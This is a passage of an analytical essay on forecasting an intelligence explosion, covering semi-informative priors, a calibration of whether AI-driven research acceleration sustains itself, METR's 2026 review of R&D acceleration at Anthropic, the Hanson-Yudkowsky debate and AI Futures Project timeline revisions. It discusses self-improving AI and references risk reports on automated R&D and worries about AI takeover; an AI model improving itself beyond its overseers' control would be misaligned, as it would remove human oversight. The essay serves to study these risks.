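Davidson offered a further possibility in his 2021 *Report on Semi-informative Priors* for Open Philanthropy. He asked what probability someone should give to the arrival of AGI if they knew only roughly when people started trying to build it, how much effort they had made and that they hadn't yet succeeded. The method treats each year as a trial. If the chance of success in the first year was q, then after n failures the chance in the next year is

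1 / (n + 1/q)

The chance falls with each failure because repeated failure suggests that the task is hard. The classical version of this method, Laplace's rule of succession, sets q at one half. It would have implied a 91 per cent chance of AGI within ten years of the field's founding in 1956, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal. Davidson compared AGI with other major scientific and technological aims and arrived at a central value for q of about 1/300. With 64 failures by 2020, this gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. He raised his overall estimate to about 8 per cent after also counting trials by research effort and compute, which had been growing quickly.

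The same formula can give a rough fallback estimate of the chance of an explosion. Each year from 2012 to 2025 counts as a failure to make three years of AI progress in one. If q is 1/100, the chance of at least one such year of rapid progress in the next ten is 8 per cent. If q is 1/30, it is 19 per cent, and if q is 1/300, it is 3 per cent. Choosing q still takes judgement, but q is a single number that others can easily challenge.

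The formula can't combine this fallback directly with Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent, because their figure assumes that AI already does all the research. A forecaster first has to multiply it by the chance that AI reaches that point within the forecast period. If that chance is 50 per cent over the next ten years, the model implies a 30 per cent chance of an explosion, ignoring any that happens before full automation. Giving equal weight to this and the 8 per cent fallback yields 19 per cent. With the same weights and fallback, a forecaster who thought full automation 90 per cent likely would get 31 per cent, and one who thought it 10 per cent likely would get 7 per cent.

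## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

A forecaster needs a fallback figure less if someone can measure the feedback directly. AI systems already do a good deal of the work at leading laboratories, so in principle researchers can check whether each better system speeds up research enough to sustain an acceleration. In 2026, economists worked out what that would take, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic looking at the company's data.

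### A calibration with one missing number

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

*r* × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The product follows a gain in algorithms once round the feedback loop. "Research effort" here combines human researchers, AI systems doing research, and experiments.

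They set *r*, the returns to software research, at 1. For the third term, they plot models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the natural logarithm of training compute and take the slope of a line through the points, which is about 6.5. Tripling a model's training compute therefore adds about seven points to its score. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, which is doubtful if many algorithmic gains depend on scale.

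If the outer terms are 1 and 6.5, the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must increase research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Their estimate of 9 per cent spreads a fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. It gives a product of about 0.6, so the loop would fade. Plausible changes to the inputs move that figure a long way in both directions:

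| Change to the calibration | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |
| Research inputs grow 4.3-fold a year instead of threefold | 0.4 |
| The true productivity gain was twofold | 0.3 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight index points | 1.1 |

The conclusion reverses if *r* is above about 1.7. If research inputs triple each year, an *r* of 1.7 means algorithmic efficiency grows six- or sevenfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates.

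The 4.3-fold row includes the compute that AI systems use while they do research, an input that has only recently become important. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this compute took a tenth of the research budget and grew 100-fold in a year, while everything else tripled, total inputs would grow about 4.3-fold and *r* would drop to about 0.76. Cunningham and colleagues leave this compute out because they think its share is still low, but they have no figure for it.

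The last row matters because an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They also describe a second way to get the middle term. If a laboratory spends its research budget efficiently, an input's elasticity equals its share of the budget. So if AI systems' computing takes 10 per cent of the budget, 1 per cent more AI labour adds 0.1 per cent to research effort. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computing per answer imply that one index point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. With a 10 per cent share, each point would therefore add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, far below 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, AI systems' computing would have to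 take about half the research budget at the top of that range, and slightly more than all of it at the bottom.

The two methods disagree by a factor of three or more unless that share is much larger than Cunningham and colleagues suppose. Either the staff overestimated how much AI helped them or the older studies understate the help that better models give, and both are quite possible. The studies used different tasks and generations of models, and nobody has repeated them with current models.

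### Counting code and asking staff

Other public measures of how much AI helps researchers are mostly counts of code and people's opinions of their own productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called the increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

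Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the code figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, provided that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and a simple calculation shows how much the result depends on them. If research output rises with the amount of code to the power *s*, where *s* is the importance of coding in research, eight times as much code gives a gain of 8^*s*, which is 2.8-fold if *s* is a half and twofold if it is a third. If half the new code is padding, the gains drop to twofold and 1.6-fold, respectively.

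Surveys give similar numbers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have had in mind METR's 2025 experiment, in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

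That experiment used early-2025 tools, so it doesn't show that AI slows anyone down now, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports, including the fourfold gain in the calibration. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have affected the answers.

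Tests of AI systems working alone don't give a single figure either. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but pass few tests of complex debugging. Nobody knows how to combine these results into an estimate of how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR instead measured how fast the models themselves were improving. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and some 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

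*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it could see, including test scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, surveys by team, and spending on AI agents over time. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

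METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes the company's internal tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking the other evidence into account, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

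The confidence interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Neither explanation would make 1.4 the right figure for Anthropic, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on which models are included.

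The measured acceleration also depends on where the analyst starts the faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's index by Forecasting AI Futures, shows progress speeding up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold, if the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5. With a different starting point, the acceleration is more than fourfold. The analysis came after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the old trend, and one outlying model can make a trend line very steep.

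Thezvi acknowledges that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. METR could add unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. These models are evidence against a single jump, but outsiders cannot check the data on them.

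Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further doubts METR raised about its own figure. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

Anthropic's own published estimates had risen from a speed-up of at least 1.5, in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.7 in the later documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher still largely because it includes newer models, so it would be a mistake to treat the three figures as measurements of a rising speed.

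Anthropic's August risk report is a better example of how much wording can hide. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

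### What the speed-up implies about algorithms

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, software (algorithms and data) must account for all of it, and software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose that half of the earlier gains came from training compute and half from software, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, and that the gains from compute continued at the same pace. For the overall rate of progress to double, the rate of software progress would have had to triple. Software progress would have had to speed up 1.6-fold for a 1.3-fold overall increase, and fivefold for a threefold increase.

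METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 per cent, but describes this judgement as substantially uncertain. Ruling out training compute removes one rival explanation, and METR found its interviews and surveys consistent with AI use having doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't judge for themselves whether 80 per cent is more reasonable than 50.

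Employees estimated an even larger effect in informal Slack polls, where users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence for two reasons. Employees put little effort into them, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount, since someone who writes code faster may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment.

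Staff told METR that AI still helps mostly by assisting people, with fully autonomous contributions playing a smaller part. METR saw signs that this part would soon grow.

METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. A new method can speed up progress for a while, whether people or AI invented it. For example, developers had earlier begun to use more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering. Epoch AI found that the resulting reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

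Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection to the 80 per cent. When AI helps researchers write and test ideas faster, additional chips for experiments become more valuable, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute at the same time. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because laboratories use much of their research compute for experiments that never become part of a finished model.

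Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent, and he argues that this result doesn't depend on the equation used.

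Whether to count the extra compute as part of AI's contribution depends on the question. If Anthropic wanted the chips only because it had AI researchers to use them, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. But anyone using METR's result to predict self-sustaining acceleration has to leave out the extra chips' contribution.

### From a speed-up to a self-sustaining acceleration

Even if everyone agreed on how much AI contributed, a doubling in the pace of progress would not show that the loop of AI speeding up AI research can sustain itself, because staff and research compute were growing too.

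Suppose a laboratory's pace of progress doubles in a year when its staff and research compute triple. In Jones's equation, tripling those inputs multiplies the pace by 3^λ, where λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, this year's AI systems would have produced only two thirds of last year's pace with last year's staff and compute, so self-improvement alone was slowing. If λ is 0.5, they would have produced 1.15 times last year's pace, so self-improvement alone was speeding up slightly. The same measured doubling is consistent with either outcome. This rough calculation ignores that slower progress would have left easier ideas to find but weaker AI systems to find them with.

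The 15 per cent threshold is another way to check whether the loop sustains itself. If each index point has to make research 15 per cent more productive, productivity has to double about every five points. Anthropic's models have recently gained roughly 29 points a year on the company's index, so productivity would have to double about every two months. The 12-fold gain in the latest staff polls was twice what employees reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The comparison is crude, because the company's index isn't directly comparable with Epoch's and the threshold is calculated by assuming that *r* is 1. But even on the staff's high estimates, it isn't clear that the loop has passed the threshold.

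METR's result is still not reassuring. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It is not confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view. But people with access to a company's internal records looked for the obstacles that Whitfill and Wu could only infer from public data, and did not find them. Several forecasters shortened their timelines in response.

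### Results on real tasks

The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from tests with clear answers, so sceptics have looked for progress on messier work. In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop was too weak by a factor of 5 to 10. The shortfall is much smaller in the 2026 calibration, where a middle term of 9 per cent needs to rise by a factor of about 1.7. In November he based his case on OpenAI's and Google's records of how their models perform on real tasks.

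METR warns that its index may exaggerate improvement, so real tasks are the right place to look. If models gained many points on the index but made little progress on the problems that laboratories actually face, the acceleration would be partly an artifact of the tests. But an AI system that cannot complete a research project alone can still make the person in charge of it much faster, and most of the speed-up that METR describes came from such assistance. Scores for unaided work could therefore miss much of the present effect. They are more informative about full automation, which requires AI systems to replace people.

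### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would narrow the range. Most of it consists of ordinary business records.

| Quantity | What outsiders have | What laboratories could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates of threefold to tenfold a year, with uncertain compute figures since 2024 | Training compute of recent models, including post-training |
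| Research staff | Total headcount, which has grown two- to threefold a year | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Compute for experiments | Its share of research compute at a few developers | Spending by research area over time |
| Compute for AI systems doing research | Almost nothing | Spending, and its share of the research budget |
| Total research spending | Partial estimates from company filings | Yearly totals, with an index of input prices |
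| Training data | Almost nothing | Spending on data |
| Effect of a better model on research | Self-reports and counts of code | Randomised trials |
| AI systems working alone | Scores on test problems | Results on real training problems, compared with people and mixed teams |

The index of input prices is necessary because wages rise while the price of computation falls quickly, so doubling spending could buy much more research or only slightly more. No existing price index suits AI research.

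Anthropic already has several of these records, since METR examined figures on headcount, efficiency, training compute and spending on AI agents. The company said its redactions withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

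His argument is stronger for some rows of the table than for others. A competitor could use a breakdown of experiments by research area to decide where to look for improvements, but would learn very little about methods from a yearly growth rate for total research spending. Relying on one outside group's judgement also has a drawback. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR found the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR could tell only because it had access to the private version, and no other laboratory has had a comparable published review.

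The middle term of the calibration is the hardest to estimate from existing records. A laboratory could measure it by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same compute for experiments. If the two models were five index points apart and each point raised productivity by 15 per cent, the teams with the newest model would be about twice as productive. At 9 per cent a point, they would be about 54 per cent more productive, so the trial would need enough teams to tell those two results apart.

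## Forecasting from past cases and expert judgement

Until laboratories run trials like that, forecasters who distrust the growth equations need other evidence. One way to get it is to find past events that resemble AI self-improvement and expect it to go roughly as they did. Psychologists call this the *outside view*, and the set of similar events is a *reference class*. The *inside view* starts from the causes at work in the particular case. For ordinary projects, the outside view is usually more accurate. People who plan a kitchen renovation step by step tend to underestimate how long it will take, and would do better to ask how long their neighbours' renovations took. It is much less clear which past events belong in the reference class for an AI system that improves itself.

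### Hanson's reference classes

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and that its effects would be enormous. In "Setting the Stage", Hanson wrote that they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 per cent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

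Hanson's main reference class was the two past jumps in economic growth, which came with farming and then industry. On his figures, these cut the economy's doubling time from 224,000 years to 909 and then to 6.3, or by factors of about 250 and 140. Another fall by a similar factor would bring it to between nine and sixteen days. In an article for *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2008, he gave a similar range of a week to a month. This growth would be spread across the whole economy. Hanson did not expect one project to leave everyone else behind, because firms trade with one another and copy one another's ideas.

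He also looked at tools that help people build better tools. In one post he imagined a company called UberTool, which seeks investment by claiming that its tools improve one another so quickly that it will soon outgrow the rest of the world. He pointed out that the engineer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s. Engelbart's team used computers to develop better computer tools, and produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext. Other people took up the inventions, and the team never pulled ahead.

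Hanson relied on such cases because new concepts are easy to invent and hard to check. He thought people should test a concept where they have plenty of data, as economists have done with their ideas about growth and innovation, before applying it to a distant future. In his view, Yudkowsky's concepts of "optimisation" and "recursion" had not passed any such test.

### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

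Yudkowsky replied that the crucial difference is that an AI that rewrites its own algorithms changes the thing that does the inventing. Farming and industry changed how people lived, and the mouse changed how Engelbart's engineers worked, but all those people still thought with the same kind of brain. In "The Weak Inside View", he argued that when the underlying causes change this much, people who try to take the outside view end up quarrelling about which past cases are similar.

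He didn't trust a detailed model either. He proposed to think through the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions only where the considerations strongly favoured one answer. This would let him say that progress should speed up at a certain point, but not that its doubling time should halve.

The closest precedent was Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It solved problems with rules of thumb, which it could also use to improve the rules themselves. Eurisko designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running, but its self-improvement then stalled because each improvement led to too few others. Yudkowsky used it as an example of self-modification that was too weak to sustain itself. A sceptic could equally say that Eurisko is the only case in the right reference class and that it failed.

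Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle or to explode, because when gains feed back into the process that produces them, steady exponential growth requires diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Jones's equation gives the same result in the long run, but over a few years a wider range of diminishing returns can produce nearly steady growth. With the values that Erdil and colleagues estimated for the chess program Stockfish, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 6 per cent longer than the last, which an observer could easily mistake for steady growth.

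A weak inside view is also hard to score. "Things should speed up" has no date, so ten uneventful years don't refute it, and nobody has shown that predictions of this kind do much better than chance. Hanson's method produces testable numbers, but it derives them from two transitions that had little in common with AI research. Neither man foresaw how the leading AI systems would be built. Hanson thought software copies of human brains would probably arrive first and Yudkowsky favoured hand-written code, but companies built today's systems by training large networks on text.

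### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to work out what evidence could settle the question. He called the key quantity *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more thinking an AI system can do after it uses its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The system can then reinvest that gain. Economists later asked almost the same question about *r*. Yudkowsky had no measurements of algorithmic efficiency, so he looked at chess programs, Moore's law (the steady doubling of components on computer chips) and human evolution.

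Yudkowsky based one argument on evolution. The human brain is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest and makes birth dangerous. Natural selection would have kept enlarging it only while the benefits of each increase outweighed these drawbacks. He inferred that returns on extra brainpower did not fall steeply anywhere between an ape's mind and a human one, because otherwise the growth would have stopped early.

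Natural selection took our ancestors from roughly an ape's abilities to ours within a few million years, even though the process itself did not improve as it produced more intelligent animals. An AI system that improves its own design process should do better. Yudkowsky concluded that AI was unlikely to hit diminishing returns near the human level. He thought this supported the direction of Good's argument, but he did not try to derive a date from it.

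He acknowledged other explanations for the growth of the brain. People compete mainly with other people, so a little extra cunning may become more useful as rivals get cleverer. Brains could then have kept growing even if each addition improved problem-solving less than the one before. More generally, natural selection favours traits that increase the number of surviving offspring, which need not rise in step with the ability to design a mind. The evidence also comes from a single lineage, and any species able to ask the question will find that intelligence was an advantage in its own lineage. So evolution gives some reason to doubt that there is a barrier to greater intelligence just above the human level, but almost no information about whether *r* is above or below 1.

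Yudkowsky's proposal for resolving the dispute has held up better. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and state which curves the historical record had already ruled out, so that people could check the claims they disagreed about.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad disputes the strong claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs unusually good evidence, and that its defenders haven't provided it.

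Thorstad's main evidence is that ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that chips are approaching physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. He then examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion made by Chalmers and by Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, and finds that both men largely assume the growth they are trying to establish.

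The Moore's law figures can also support the case for an explosion. In Bloom and colleagues' data, the density of components on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 7 per cent, so density doubled roughly five times for each doubling of research effort. This gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. The number is not a reliable guide to AI algorithms, because chips depend on factories and because it comes from the same shortcut that gave a misleading answer for Stockfish. But the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find without getting hard enough to prevent an explosion.

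Whether the claim requires extraordinary evidence depends on the choice of reference class. A hundredfold jump in the growth rate would be extraordinary by the standards of the past century, but it has happened twice in Hanson's record of two million years. Thorstad's objections are also weak against more modest outcomes. If progress became ten times as fast and a shortage of chips stopped it after three years, he would be right about the strong claim, but the world would still have changed enormously. His point about bottlenecks is the hardest to answer, since Whitfill and Wu's data on labour and compute support opposite conclusions.

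### How the AI 2027 forecasters' dates moved

Forecasters who trust neither equations nor past cases can ask people who know the field. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates are useful for testing such judgement because the group has publicly revised them several times.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, became known for a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that its technical predictions held up but most of its political and cultural ones did not. For example, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves while they reason, and his estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was close. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024, almost two years after they began, and a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Nardo attributes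 the technical successes largely to a willingness to take straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously. That takes skill, but forecasting an intelligence explosion requires predicting when the line will bend.

The table shows how the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have changed. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

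| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Shortly before METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| After METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

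At the start, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but his median was already later because he also gave some probability to much later dates.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that the new model of December 2025, which has a smaller early speed-up, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project said that this article and one in *The Guardian* contained substantial errors. Kokotajlo said his forecast had always been later than 2027 and was now "a bit longer still", at around 2030.

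In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. Measurable progress had averaged about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's final stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI's boost to research lagged far behind the average, reaching by their estimate only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted.

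The April revision moved the forecast for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including new models and a shorter estimated doubling time for METR's time horizon, which Kokotajlo lowered from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought full automation required, from three years of human work to one, because a new Claude model impressed him. With a constant doubling time of four months, that change would by itself move the date forward by more than six months.

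In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. They had added two methods that don't rely on the time horizon, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. METR's report on Anthropic appeared less than three months later.

### Five routes to 2027

In their 10 November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that METR's findings implied AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

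They reached their dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
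| Run the existing model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The rough agreement among these five methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because most of them depend on about a year of data from one company, much of it about the same few models. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the latest models happened to be unusually good, several of these dates would all move later.

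The February date is the least secure. A 1.7-fold speed-up by November had a very low probability in the model, so the runs that match it have extreme input values. Lifland and colleagues suspect an error in the model and list possible causes, but don't settle on one. If the model is faulty, filtering its runs selects those that got one number right, possibly for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later.

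### What a 4 per cent surprise shows

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model's estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. One such miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because calibration means that events given a 4 per cent chance happen about 4 per cent of the time, which can't be judged from a single event.

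The miss counts against the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80 per cent confident in a model that gave the speed-up a 4 per cent chance, and had put the other 20 per cent on a rival model that gave it 30 per cent. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should be about 65 per cent confident in the rival, so the model that looked reliable in August would no longer be the best guide.

A large revision can also be justified. Forecasters who think a result is very unlikely, but would move all their dates forward if it happened, have to make a large revision when it does. A series of revisions in the same direction would be more worrying, because forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now. The project's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. Those are too few revisions to establish a pattern, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz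 thinks many people had been slow to react. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up in September, and he asks why people needed METR to confirm it.

How surprised anyone should be depends on where the true figure lies within METR's range. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24-fold. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so if the true figure is at the low end of METR's range, his forecast was right and there is no need to revise existing models.

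Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a second company, OpenAI, soon published contrary evidence. Its data were richer than METR could publish and showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, even though many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

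Anthropic may be ahead, in which case its figures are the better guide to 2027. But forecasters who moved their dates by years because of one company's partly redacted data should be willing to move them part of the way back because of another's. The number of people who changed their minds in November adds little to the case, because most of them were reacting to the same report, and Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI takeover as a small world.

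### Dates for different things

One of those people was Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, and said he was speaking for himself. He had already explained his reasons in three lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He expects AI to start automating AI research in the same way that it has begun to automate mathematics. But mathematics is a single case, and a favourable one, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment.

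Ege Erdil, lead author of *Estimating Idea Production*, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), another of Patel's interviews, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is compatible with his 20 per cent estimate because he spreads the rest of his probability over many later years.

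Larger groups give dates both earlier and later than Erdil's 2040, though the latest available figures are from before METR's report. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record at predicting world events, said 2047. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had two questions about general AI on 26 July, with median dates of August 2028 and October 2032.

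| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Replaces all of a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Much better than people at almost everything | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Metaculus, easier question | Passes a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests | Median of August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | Passes a long conversation test and others, and assembles a model car | Median of October 2032 |
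| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of the gap of more than twenty years between these forecasts comes from differences in the questions. An AI system could take over machine-learning research while remaining worse than a good nurse manager or barrister at parts of their jobs, and it would not meet the experts' definition until it caught up in the last of these occupations. The harder Metaculus question requires robotics, which an AI with superhuman research ability might lack.

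The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If the typical expert puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent, and the chance by 2050 at half of that, the chance by 2050 is 40 per cent and the unconditional median is later. The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that neither companies nor governments slow development, so their dates are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be.

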